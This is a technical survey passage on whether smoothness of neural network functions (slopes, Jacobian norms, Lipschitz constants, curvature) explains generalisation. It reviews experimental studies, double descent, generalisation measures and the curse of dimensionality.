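Volhejn and Lampert tested whether gradient descent on random batches ends at or near the smoothest function that fits the data exactly, which is a stronger claim than that it produces fairly smooth functions. They built 45 small problems from MNIST, one for each pair of digits, with targets −1 and 1. On each, they trained two-layer ReLU networks with 256 hidden units until the training loss fell below 0.00001. They then applied their two measures of slope (gradient norm and function path length) and two of bending (gradient path length and weights product).

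Volhejn and Lampert first tested whether roughness rises with dataset size. Any function that fits a dataset also fits every part of it, so the smoothest fit to the whole dataset cannot be smoother than the smoothest fit to a part. If gradient descent finds the smoothest fit, roughness should never fall as the dataset grows. They trained on 64 examples, then 128, and so on up to 8,192, and computed the rank correlation between dataset size and roughness, which is 1 if roughness rises every time. For the second test, they added each measure to the training objective as a penalty, made the penalty as strong as they could while still reaching the same training loss, and checked whether the resulting functions were smoother than those from ordinary training.

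| Measure | Rank correlation with dataset size | Ordinary training | With penalty | Lowest conceivable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Function path length | 0.07 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Gradient path length | 1.0 | 2.62 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Weights product | 1.0 | 12.84 | 11.57 | 0 |

For the two slope measures, roughness depended little on the size of the dataset, and the penalty closed about 70% of the gap to the lowest conceivable value. Volhejn and Lampert therefore rejected the idea that gradient descent minimises slope. With ordinary training, however, the function path length was already within 17% of its lowest conceivable value. This means that along a straight line between two images, the network's output rises or falls with little back-and-forth.

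For the two bending measures, roughness rose with every increase in the data, and the penalties lowered it by only about 10%. These results are consistent with gradient descent nearly minimising bending, but they don't prove it. Any other quantity that rises as the data become harder to fit would also pass the first test. The second test relied on gradient descent to find the smoother networks, so it could miss functions that gradient descent cannot easily reach. Stronger penalties also stopped the networks from reaching the required training loss. Volhejn and Lampert acknowledge that much smoother solutions may exist.

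Volhejn and Lampert also started the networks with weights a tenth of the usual size, because small initial weights were known to give smoother functions. One reason applies to two-layer ReLU networks. When training steps are very small, the difference between each unit's squared output weight and the squared length of its input weights and bias stays constant. A unit that starts near zero therefore keeps its input and output weights roughly balanced, as weight decay would make them. Balance alone does not make the path norm small, though, and Mulayoff and colleagues cite work suggesting that training with very small steps reaches the solution with the smallest weights only as the initial weights shrink to zero. Volhejn and Lampert tested one architecture with a single hidden layer on one set of simple images, and left deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

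## Does smoothness predict test error in experiments?

Training tends to produce smooth functions, but the smoother of two trained networks won't necessarily predict better. Researchers have tested this by training many networks with different settings and comparing each one's smoothness with its test error. Such a study can show that the two are correlated, but not, on its own, that one causes the other, because the setting that differed, such as the learning rate, may have affected both.

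### 335,671 fully connected networks

In 2018, Novak and colleagues published the first very large study. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The networks had from 1 to 65,536 units per layer and from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions, five optimisers and several learning rates, batch sizes and scales of initial weights. Most of the analysis used only networks that classified every training image correctly, 2,160 of them on CIFAR-10. These networks have no training error, so their generalisation gap equals their test error, and a high test error cannot come from a failure to fit the training data.

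Among these networks, the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities at test images rose with the generalisation gap, as it did on the other image datasets in the study. The final training loss predicted generalisation much less well. The network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some networks that generalised worse.

The number of linear pieces a network crosses along a path through input space did not generally track the generalisation gap, either for the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks or for 2,097 networks on CIFAR-100. A large network has more units that can switch on or off, so its count is high even if each switch changes the function's slope only slightly.

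Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. They changed the labels from true to random, added data augmentation, replaced a saturating activation function with ReLU, or switched from full-batch to small-batch training. In each comparison, the network with the smaller generalisation gap had the smaller Jacobian norm. The count of linear pieces followed the same pattern except in the comparison of full and small batches. Differences in network size can't explain these results, but the changed setting could still have lowered the Jacobian norm and the gap separately.

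### Slope or confidence

The slope of a probability p contains a factor of about p(1 − p), so the Jacobian norm of the probabilities also depends on how confident the network is. This factor is 0.0099 whether the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Novak and colleagues worked out that, if the scores are about equally steep everywhere, an image the network gets confidently right has about the same small slope as one it gets confidently wrong.

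Measurements on 1,000 test images followed this formula closely, so within a network, differences in norm between images came largely from confidence. Most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

The same effect probably explains part of the correlation between networks. A network that is unsure about many test images has a high average norm and is likely to make many mistakes. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm of the raw scores, which does not contain the factor p(1 − p), predicted test performance less well. The norm of the probabilities may still be useful for comparing networks, since computing it requires no labels, but its correlation with test error is weaker evidence that smoother functions predict better.

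### Convolutional and residual networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the comparison to convolutional and residual networks. They added normally distributed noise to each test image and recorded the variance of the resulting change in the outputs, which they called sensitivity. They trained popular image architectures with different numbers of channels and hidden units on part of CIFAR-10, ten times each. The correlation between the logarithms of test loss and sensitivity was 0.97.

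Their explanation uses the variance of a network's predictions across training runs, which is one component of test error. Under strong assumptions about the weights and inputs, they showed that this variance grows in proportion to the sensitivity. If the training loss is close to zero, the test loss should then grow roughly as the square root of the sensitivity, and the measurements fitted this prediction well.

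In a separate comparison of four architectures (VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34), the correlations with test loss were much lower:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm of the probabilities | 0.12 |
| Jacobian norm of the scores | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity of the probabilities | 0.38 |
| Sensitivity of the scores | 0.65 |

In the experiments by Forouzesh and colleagues, the scores were more informative than the probabilities, the reverse of what Novak and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Forouzesh and colleagues compared smoothness with test loss, whereas Novak and colleagues compared it with classification errors. Doubling all of a network's scores quadruples the variance of their changes, and so the sensitivity. On an image that the network gets badly wrong, the cross-entropy loss is about equal to the wrong class's lead over the correct one, so it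 doubles. If such mistakes account for most of the test loss, the loss grows as the square root of the sensitivity while accuracy stays the same. The scale of the scores alone could therefore produce the predicted relation.

The printed formula for the sensitivity of the probabilities averages the change over the classes before taking the variance. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this average change is always zero, and so is its variance. The accompanying description instead averages the variance over the classes, which avoids the problem.

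Forouzesh and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, dropout and max-pooling each lowered both sensitivity and test loss, as did making a network deeper instead of wider. Sensitivity predicted test loss even before training. An untrained network has learned nothing from the data, so this correlation must come from the architecture and the initial weights, which may also explain some of the correlation after training.

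### Slopes peak where a network can only just fit the data

In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which networks can just fit the training data. Several groups asked whether steepness follows the same curve.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. They tracked the network's steepest slope at any training image, its average slope and the product of the layers' spectral norms. All three rose with width until the interpolation threshold and then fell, as the test loss did. Fully connected networks and vision transformers gave similar results on other datasets, as did training with squared error. Explicit regularisation reduced the peak in both the test loss and the Lipschitz bounds.

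Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, independently found the same pattern. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s at widths from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels corrupted. They left out weight decay and batch normalisation so that only the width changed. The typical spectral norm of the Jacobian at training images peaked near the interpolation threshold. The pattern also appeared in vision transformers and machine translation.

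A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with p independent standard normal inputs, and the labels are pure noise with variance 1. The model f(x) = w·x is fitted by least squares, using the shortest w if several fit exactly. The slope of f is ‖w‖ everywhere. The average of ‖w‖² is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101. On a new example, w·x has variance ‖w‖², so the average test error is 1 plus the average of ‖w‖².

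| Inputs p | Average training error | Average squared slope | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

When p is close to 100, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the noise along those directions takes very large weights. With many more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the shortest one gives a gentle slope. The slope determines the test error in this example only because the true function is flat. If the true function were w*·x, the excess error would be ‖w − w*‖², which could be large even for a fit with a gentle slope.

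Khromov and Singh give a more general argument for networks. They bound the variance between networks trained from different random starting weights by a multiple of the networks' squared Lipschitz constants, plus a constant. This is only an upper bound, so steep networks could still make similar predictions. They left a matching lower bound to future work.

Changing the network's width in these experiments affected more than the slope. Gamba and colleagues found that the average loss curvature also peaked at the interpolation threshold, so their results cannot separate the effect of a smooth function from that of a flat minimum. They took a similar peak in the product of spectral norms as a sign that the pattern holds away from the training data. But this product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, so the two need not peak at the same width.

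Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 128 and found that geometric complexity also followed double descent. Test loss plotted against geometric complexity formed a rough U, so the smoothest networks did not have the lowest test loss. Networks at the smooth end of a U-shaped curve are typically too simple to capture the pattern in the data.

### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

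*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks differed in batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser, but all were trained to the same loss threshold. The measures included norms of the weights, the path norm, margins, the distance the weights moved during training and the sharpness of the minimum.

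They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated measure and −1 for a reversed ranking.

The measure based on the product of the layers' spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so networks with larger products tended to generalise better. Many other norm-based measures also had negative correlations, specifically when training involved randomness. Sharpness measures did best overall.

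This seems to conflict with Gamba and colleagues' finding that the product of spectral norms rose and fell with test error, but the experiments varied different things. Gamba and colleagues changed only the width, used partly wrong labels and focused on the region around the interpolation threshold. Jiang and colleagues changed depth and six other settings. Depth alone can raise the product by a factor of hundreds while the true Lipschitz constant hardly changes, as in the small networks of Scaman and Virmaux. The product can therefore track test error within one family of networks and fail to do so across several.

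Jiang and colleagues required that a measure not use held-out data. The Jacobian norm of Novak and colleagues uses test images, though not their labels, so the spectral-norm result does not refute it. Jiang and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions from networks trained on random labels, because the labels change the dataset artificially. This warning applies to one of Novak and colleagues' four paired comparisons.

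Adding a penalty on a smoothness measure may fail to show that the measure matters, because ordinary training may already keep it low. This could be one reason why penalties on the Jacobian have often raised accuracy only slightly.

### Why average correlations mislead

A measure can rank networks well without having anything to do with why they generalise. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. In their data, it would reach a rank correlation of 0.362. They therefore also computed the correlation within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the groups and then over the seven settings. The depth measure scored 0.11 by this method.

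*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that even these averages hide failures. Suppose a measure predicts which of two networks has the larger gap, and it is always right in nine experimental settings and always wrong in the tenth. Its average error is only 10%, but it misses whatever explains generalisation in the tenth setting. The paper proposes judging a measure by its worst setting.

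*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* reports tests of 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples. In the worst case, no measure did better than a coin flip. Every measure, including those that did well on average, was always wrong under some change.

Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data. None reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, although some measures based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomly perturbed networks, were right in a large share of cases. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Under the worst-case standard, a single bad setting is enough to fail a measure. This suits a test of whether a measure explains generalisation everywhere, but it would reject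 some measures that are useful for a narrower purpose.

Dziugaite and colleagues used the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to show why a norm can predict error without causing it. The length of the classifier's weight vector gives a bound on its error, and in practice the bound may follow the error closely. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training changes the bound without changing any prediction. The length depends on the data and the training method, so it carries information about the error only as long as nobody changes it directly. The slope of a classifier's scores has the same weakness.

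More recently, *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. It scores their fragility for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The number of parameters, which training cannot change, scores 0 throughout. For other measures, the score can depend on the network and dataset. A measure based on the ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm scores about 0.09 for one combination and 0.42 for another.

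### Does label noise make a network rougher or smoother?

The higher Jacobian norm that Novak and colleagues found with random labels seems to conflict with the fall in geometric complexity that Dherin and colleagues saw as they added wrong labels. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Novak and colleagues | Dherin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All true or all random | 0% to 25% wrong |
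| Time of measurement | After fitting every training label | At the highest test accuracy |
| Outputs | Probabilities | Scores |
| Location | Test images | Training images |

When in training the measurements are made probably matters most. If some labels are wrong, test accuracy usually peaks before the network has memorised them. This supports the earlier suggestion that Dherin and colleagues' networks had not yet memorised most of the wrong labels, while Novak and colleagues' networks had memorised all of them.

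Wrong labels that the network has not memorised also keep its scores small. If 5% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine other classes, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives the main class a probability of 0.95 and each other class about 0.0056. The main class's score must then exceed the others by ln 171, or about 5.1. With 25% wrong labels, the best difference is ln 27, or about 3.3. With clean labels, the difference can grow without limit. If the function otherwise keeps its shape, going from 5% to 25% wrong labels shrinks its slopes by a factor of 1.6 and its geometric complexity by a factor of 2.4.

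Dherin and colleagues explained the fall differently. They cited a theoretical result that noise added to the labels during training pushes a network towards small gradients with respect to its weights, and they argued that small gradients with respect to the inputs follow. But in their experiments they corrupted the labels once, before training. A network can eventually memorise fixed errors but not errors that change at every step, so the cited result does not directly cover these experiments.

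Khromov and Singh found both effects in one experiment. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. At a given width, the steepest slope at the training images rose and then fell as the share of shuffled labels increased. They attribute the rise to the network fitting the noise, and the fall to there being more noise than it can fit. In their thought experiment, the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1. If the network cannot memorise them, its best prediction is 0 everywhere, a function with zero slope. Very wide networks fitted random labels with gentler slopes than narrower ones did, as the law of Bubeck and Sellke suggests.

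### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small images. Smoothness is harder to measure for text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Researchers therefore usually measure slopes with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) made networks smoother and measured the effect on test performance in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*. Their method, DIPNet, adds normally distributed noise to the input of every layer, both in training and in use, and learns how much noise each layer should receive. To make a prediction, it runs the network several times and averages the outputs. Averaging a function over nearby inputs flattens its narrow steep regions, and Hao and colleagues prove a version of this for a single layer. They report better test performance for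 vision transformers, language models and residual networks, with the largest gains under deliberate attacks or when the test data differ from the training data.

These results are more than a correlation because the researchers changed the network instead of only measuring it, but they do not isolate the effect of smoothness. Averaging several noisy predictions can raise accuracy the way an ensemble of different networks does, and the training objective also penalises disagreement between the noisy runs.

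Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, studied quantised language models, which store each weight in only a few bits to save memory. They computed the gradient of LLaMA-2-7B's prediction loss with respect to the input embeddings. This gradient grew as the number of bits fell, and it was already noticeably larger at 3 bits, where quantisation had raised the loss only a little.

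The size of this gradient is an imperfect measure of smoothness. Like the gradient in double backpropagation, it equals Jᵀ(p − y), so it also depends on the prediction error p − y. If quantisation makes the predictions worse, the gradient can grow even if the Jacobian J does not change. Xu and colleagues also trained small models with weights limited to about 1.58 bits. These models' gradients were nearly identical to those of full-precision models at the embeddings and differed only at later layers.

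To test whether smoothness matters, Xu and colleagues quantised existing models with the goal of matching the original model's gradients as well as its outputs. The table shows average accuracy in percent on nine multiple-choice tests, with 2-bit weights.

| Model | Full precision | Matching outputs | Matching outputs and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62.01 | 46.03 | 46.67 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64.61 | 51.15 | 51.51 |
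| Qwen-3-0.6B | 49.01 | 38.86 | 39.22 |

Matching the gradients recovered 3% to 4% of the accuracy lost to quantisation. This goal rewards copying the original model more closely, whether or not that model is smooth, so even this small gain may not come from smoothness.

In the experiment with the 1.58-bit models, Xu and colleagues used something closer to an ordinary roughness penalty, adding the squared gradient at an early hidden layer to the training loss. Average accuracy rose from 38.52% to 38.64% for a model with 0.4 billion weights, from 34.20% to 35.09% for one with 1 billion, and from 34.74% to 34.89% for one with 1.7 billion. Two of these gains are below 0.2 percentage points, and the penalised models did worse on some individual tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that a quantised model's performance depends mainly on fitting accuracy and that smoothness complements it.

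## Why smoothness says less when there are many inputs

With one input, a smooth curve cannot stray far between closely spaced data points. With many inputs, the points are far apart unless there are astronomically many of them, so a smooth function can vary almost freely between them. Roughness penalties that average over the input space also constrain the function less, because it can bend sharply in regions too small to affect the average.

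### How many examples a smooth function needs

A grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 100 points in a unit square and 10¹⁰ in a ten-dimensional unit cube. The centre of each grid cell is still 0.05√d from the nearest point, where d is the number of inputs. That distance is 0.16 for ten inputs and 0.5 for 100. The nearest-point bound on the error is proportional to this distance.

If the true function has more derivatives, a method can make use of more distant examples. Suppose it estimates the function at x by averaging the noisy labels in a cube with sides of length h around x. With suitable weights, the systematic error for a function with s bounded derivatives is about hˢ. About nhᵈ of the n examples lie in the cube, so the noise adds a squared error of about 1/(nhᵈ). The total, h²ˢ + 1/(nhᵈ), is lowest when h is about n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of about

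n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions, as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) recounts. The table shows the rate for functions with two derivatives.

| Inputs d | Squared error shrinks like | Extra data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | 18 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−0.67) | 32 times |
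| 10 | n^(−0.29) | 3,200 times |
| 40 | n^(−0.09) | 10¹¹ times |
| 100 | n^(−0.04) | 10²⁶ times |

This growth is the curse of dimensionality. With 100 inputs and a million examples, the best h is 0.88, so the method averages over most of every input's range and hardly distinguishes one point from another. Having more derivatives compensates, but a function of 100 inputs would need 200 to match the rate for one input and two derivatives. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that the error does not shrink to zero if the number of inputs grows as fast as log n, which is about 14 for a million examples.

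Stone's formula describes what happens as n grows without limit. At ordinary sample sizes, the error can be even larger than the formula predicts, according to *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021). One reason is that a function of 100 inputs has 5,050 different second derivatives, and the formula absorbs such numbers into a constant.

### A narrow bump adds almost nothing to an averaged penalty

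With several inputs, the natural counterpart of the spline penalty is the integral of all the squared mth derivatives. For a bump of height 1 and radius r, the squared mth derivatives are about 1/r²ᵐ over a volume proportional to rᵈ, so the bump adds about

r^(d−2m)

With second derivatives (m = 2) and r = 0.1, this is 1,000 for one input, 1 for four inputs and 10⁻⁶ for ten. The exact values include a constant factor, which happens to be about 29 for both one and ten inputs when the bump is (1 − t²)³, where t is the distance from the centre divided by r.

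This lets a function fit noise with very little added roughness. Suppose 1,000 random points lie in a unit cube with ten inputs, and every label contains an error of 1 or −1. Bumps of radius 0.1 around the points probably do not overlap, so a function can fit all the errors by adding one bump per point. This reduces the sum of squared errors by 1,000 and increases the integral by about 0.029. The penalty's weight λ would have to exceed 34,000 to outweigh that reduction, and halving the bumps' radius raises this threshold 64-fold.

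Most of the damage occurs away from the bumps. Since the bumps can match any labels, the rest of the function no longer has to fit the data and can be any function with zero penalty, which for m = 2 means any plane. In the limit, the penalised fit reproduces every training label but elsewhere predicts a plane unrelated to them.

A narrow bump does have a large Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope of the bump above is about 1.7/r, or 17 for r = 0.1, whatever the number of inputs. But with enough inputs the bumps can be wide, as in Bubeck and Sellke's smooth fit to points on a sphere. Among 1,000 random points in a unit cube with 100 inputs, the closest two are almost certainly more than 2.4 apart, so bumps of radius 1.2 can fit any labels between −1 and 1 with a slope of at most 1.4. A new random point almost certainly lies outside every bump, so the prediction there is 0.

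### Thin plate splines

Thin plate splines generalise the smoothing spline to several inputs, and their definition excludes the bumps. The name compares the fitted surface to a thin sheet of metal that resists bending. With two inputs u and v, the usual penalty is

λ ∫∫ (f_uu² + 2f_uv² + f_vv²) du dv

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. In general one chooses the order m of the derivatives, but m must be larger than d/2. This is the condition under which the exponent d − 2m is negative, so that a narrower bump always adds more to the penalty.

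The formula for the solution shows the same limit. According to *Truly optimal low rank thin plate spline smoothing* (2026), the solution is a polynomial of degree below m plus a weighted sum of one function per data point, each a multiple of ‖x − xⱼ‖^(2m−d), with an extra logarithm if d is even. For d = 1 and m = 2, the function is a multiple of |x − xⱼ|³, which gives the cubic spline. If 2m were less than d, the exponent would be negative and the function would be infinite at the data point. According to *Robust Functional Regression with Discretely Sampled Predictors* (2023), 2m > d is exactly the condition under which a function's value at a single point is well defined for this penalty. When the condition fails, one can change the value at a data point while barely changing the penalty, so comparing that value with the label means little.

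Raising m has disadvantages. The penalty ignores polynomials of degree below m, because their mth derivatives are zero, and their number grows quickly with m. With ten inputs, m must be at least 6, and there are 3,003 independent polynomials of degree 5 or less, so a thin plate spline needs at least that many examples to determine the part it does not penalise. With 100 inputs, m must be at least 51 and the number is about 2 × 10⁴⁰. Avoiding the bumps this way also means assuming far more about the true function, which must have m derivatives for the method to reach Stone's rate for that smoothness.

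Weight decay on two-layer ReLU networks avoids bumps in a similar way, because the measure it imposes uses derivatives of order d + 1, which also rises with the number of inputs, d.

### Spikes in semi-supervised learning

Such spikes appear in practice in semi-supervised learning, where only a few of many examples have labels. A popular method connects nearby examples in a graph and finds the function that matches the known labels and has the smallest total squared difference between connected examples. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, studied a more general version that raises the differences to the power p. As the number of unlabelled examples grows, the penalty approaches an integral of ‖∇f‖ᵖ, weighted by the square of the data's density.

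They then calculated the penalty for a function that equals 1 everywhere except in a spike of radius ε, where it falls to 0 at one labelled point. The slope in the spike is 1/ε and its volume is proportional to εᵈ, so the penalty is at most of order ε^(d−p). If p is below d, the penalty shrinks to zero as the spike narrows, and a slightly different spike gives the same result for p = d. The usual choice, p = 2, therefore fails when there are two or more inputs, because the method predicts nearly the same value everywhere except in narrow spikes at the labelled points. The argument also holds if the method minimises squared error instead of matching the labels exactly.

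With more labels the spikes disappear. For p = 2, *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) puts the threshold at a labelled fraction of about ε², where ε is now the distance within which the graph connects examples. Penalising derivatives of order above d/2 also prevents spikes in the limit, as it does for thin plate splines. However, *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) notes that the spikes can return if ε shrinks too slowly as the number of examples grows.

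El Alaoui and colleagues recommend p = d + 1, the smallest whole number that rules out spikes. As p increases, the penalty approaches a limit on the steepest slope, which ignores where the data are. In their example with one input, the true function is flat except for a steep climb across a narrow gap of half-width ε that contains few examples. Their error bound for p = 2 does not depend on ε, but their error bound for limiting the steepest slope grows like ε^(−2/3) as the gap narrows, a factor of about 22 at ε = 0.01. Simulations showed the same pattern.

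A limit on the average slope can rule out spikes if slope is defined differently. *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) defines the slope at x as the largest ratio of output change to distance between x and any other point, then averages over x. For a bump of height 1 at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the slope at distance t from the centre is at least 1/t, even where the function is flat. With ten inputs and data spread evenly over the ball, the average is at least 10/9, however narrow the bump.

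Ashlagi and colleagues proved that this average can replace the Lipschitz constant in bounds on the generalisation gap, which answers the question that the flawed theorem of Munn and colleagues left open. But their bound is still subject to the curse of dimensionality. It shrinks like n^(−1/(8d)), so with ten inputs, halving it takes about 10²⁴ times as much data.

### When small distances matter

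Smoothness is only as useful as the distance used to measure it. Pixel distance can be small between images of different classes, as in the earlier example of the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple. The other adds random noise of the same total size as that change, and the bird is still easy to recognise.

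They tested what happens to a network that is too insensitive to such changes. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched for a similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, then altered the digit to resemble it. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. When each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.4, automatic alterations succeeded for 37% of digits and alterations by hand for 88%.

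The network under test was mathematically proven to predict the correct original class for 87% of test digits after any change of that size. If such a change alters which digit one of these images shows, the network's answer is guaranteed to be wrong. On the altered images, the network's predictions matched the human judges' labels 60% of the time for the automatic method and 12% for the alterations by hand.

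*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) had found the same weakness in other networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the class-specific content of almost any image could be changed without changing the network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to such alterations than ordinary networks. None of these results concerns average test error, because the altered images do not come from the same source as the data. They do show that a network can have low sensitivity to pixel changes without having learned the classes.

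A better distance would solve the problem, but finding one is no easier than classifying the images. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for any distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another, because one could then classify every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Rosca and colleagues suggest also setting a lower limit on how much the output must change. This rules out constant functions, but a lower limit based on pixel distance does not distinguish noise from a change of class.

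For some tasks, copying the label of the nearest example does not work. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so changing any single bit changes the label. Suppose a network has seen all but one of the 1,048,576 possible lists of 20 bits. Copying the label of any of the missing list's 20 nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer. If the network has instead seen 10,000 random lists of 100 bits, the nearest one to a new list differs from it in roughly 30 places. That number is about as likely to be odd as even, so copying the nearest label is right only about half the time.

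The Lipschitz constant does not reflect this difficulty. Lists of d bits are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and any two corners are at least 1 apart. So for any assignment of the labels 0 and 1 to the 2ᵈ corners, even a random one, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that fits it. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ corners, and if the labels are random, those in the training set carry no information about the others. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that for every learning method there is a data distribution on which the number of examples needed to learn a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with d.

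### Spiky functions that predict well

Low curvature does not guarantee good predictions, and it is not required for them either. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) built functions that use very sharp spikes to fit noisy labels exactly and still predict nearly as well as possible.

They used kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The kernel k is largest when its two inputs are the same and falls as they move apart. Let K be the matrix of similarities between training points, y the vector of labels and ρ the strength of the penalty. The weights that solve (K + ρI)α = y give a smooth fit that does not follow the noise exactly. At the training point xⱼ, this fit misses the label by ραⱼ.

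Suppose we add a second kernel of height ρ, so narrow that it is practically zero between different training points. The similarity matrix becomes K + ρI, so an exact fit with the combined kernel has the same weights α as the smooth fit. Its prediction is the smooth fit plus Σ ραᵢ s(x, xᵢ), where s is the narrow kernel with height 1. At xⱼ this sum is ραⱼ, exactly the amount by which the smooth fit missed the label, so the new function passes through every noisy label. Almost everywhere else the sum is close to zero, so the predictions stay close to those of the smooth fit. With a suitable ρ, the error shrinks at Stone's rate up to a factor of log² n.

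The spikes have to be sharp when there are few inputs. Haas and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of inputs and a range of standard kernels. If a function fits the training data more closely than the noise level, its error never falls below a certain share of the noise variance unless its derivatives are much larger than those of the smoothest exact fit. Without such large derivatives, each noisy label the function follows spoils the prediction in a region of volume about 1/n, where n is the number of training points, and n such regions cover a constant share of the input space. The same holds for very wide ReLU networks whose weights barely move during training.

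With more inputs, the spikes can be wider, because the closest two training points are farther apart and the spikes only have to be narrower than that distance. There are about n² pairs of points, and with d inputs two random points are within a distance r of each other with probability about rᵈ, so the smallest distance is about n^(−2/d). For 1,000 points it is 0.000001 with one input, 0.001 with two, 0.25 with ten and 0.87 with 100. The width that Haas and colleagues require is smaller only by a logarithmic factor. With many inputs, a function can therefore fit the noise harmlessly without bending sharply.

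They also trained a network this way. Instead of the ReLU, each of its 20,000 units used

ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4)

The added wave is barely visible, but its second derivative reaches 141. On 15 noisy points from a circle, an ordinary ReLU network followed the noise and predicted badly, while the network with the wave fitted all the points and had nearly the lowest possible test error. Removing the wave after training left the smooth part of the function. This was one tiny problem, and other choices of amplitude and frequency did worse. Haas and colleagues do not know how to design such units for more complex networks and data. Even here, the smooth part makes the predictions, and the spikes are harmless because new inputs almost never fall on them. An input very close to a training point would get a bad answer.

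### Data that vary in few directions

A common reply to the curse of dimensionality is that real data occupy a small part of the input space. Photographs of faces vary with the pose, the lighting and the person, which take far fewer numbers to describe than an image has pixels. The bumps, the grid and Stone's rate then depend on this smaller number, the intrinsic dimension, instead of the number of inputs.

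*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) supports this with experiments. The researchers tested the estimates of intrinsic dimension on images from GANs, where it has a known upper limit. For example, a generator that turns 16 random numbers into an image cannot produce data with an intrinsic dimension above 16. They then trained classifiers on real and synthetic data. The number of examples the classifiers needed was closely related to the intrinsic dimension, while the number of pixels had little effect.

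The problem is much smaller when measured by the data's intrinsic dimension, but it remains. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, although its images have 150,528 inputs. At 40 dimensions, a method that assumes only that the true rule has two derivatives needs 10¹¹ times as much data to cut its error tenfold. The theory also assumes that the true rule is smooth along the directions in which the data vary. Even within a 40-dimensional surface, a bump adds almost nothing to an averaged second-derivative penalty.

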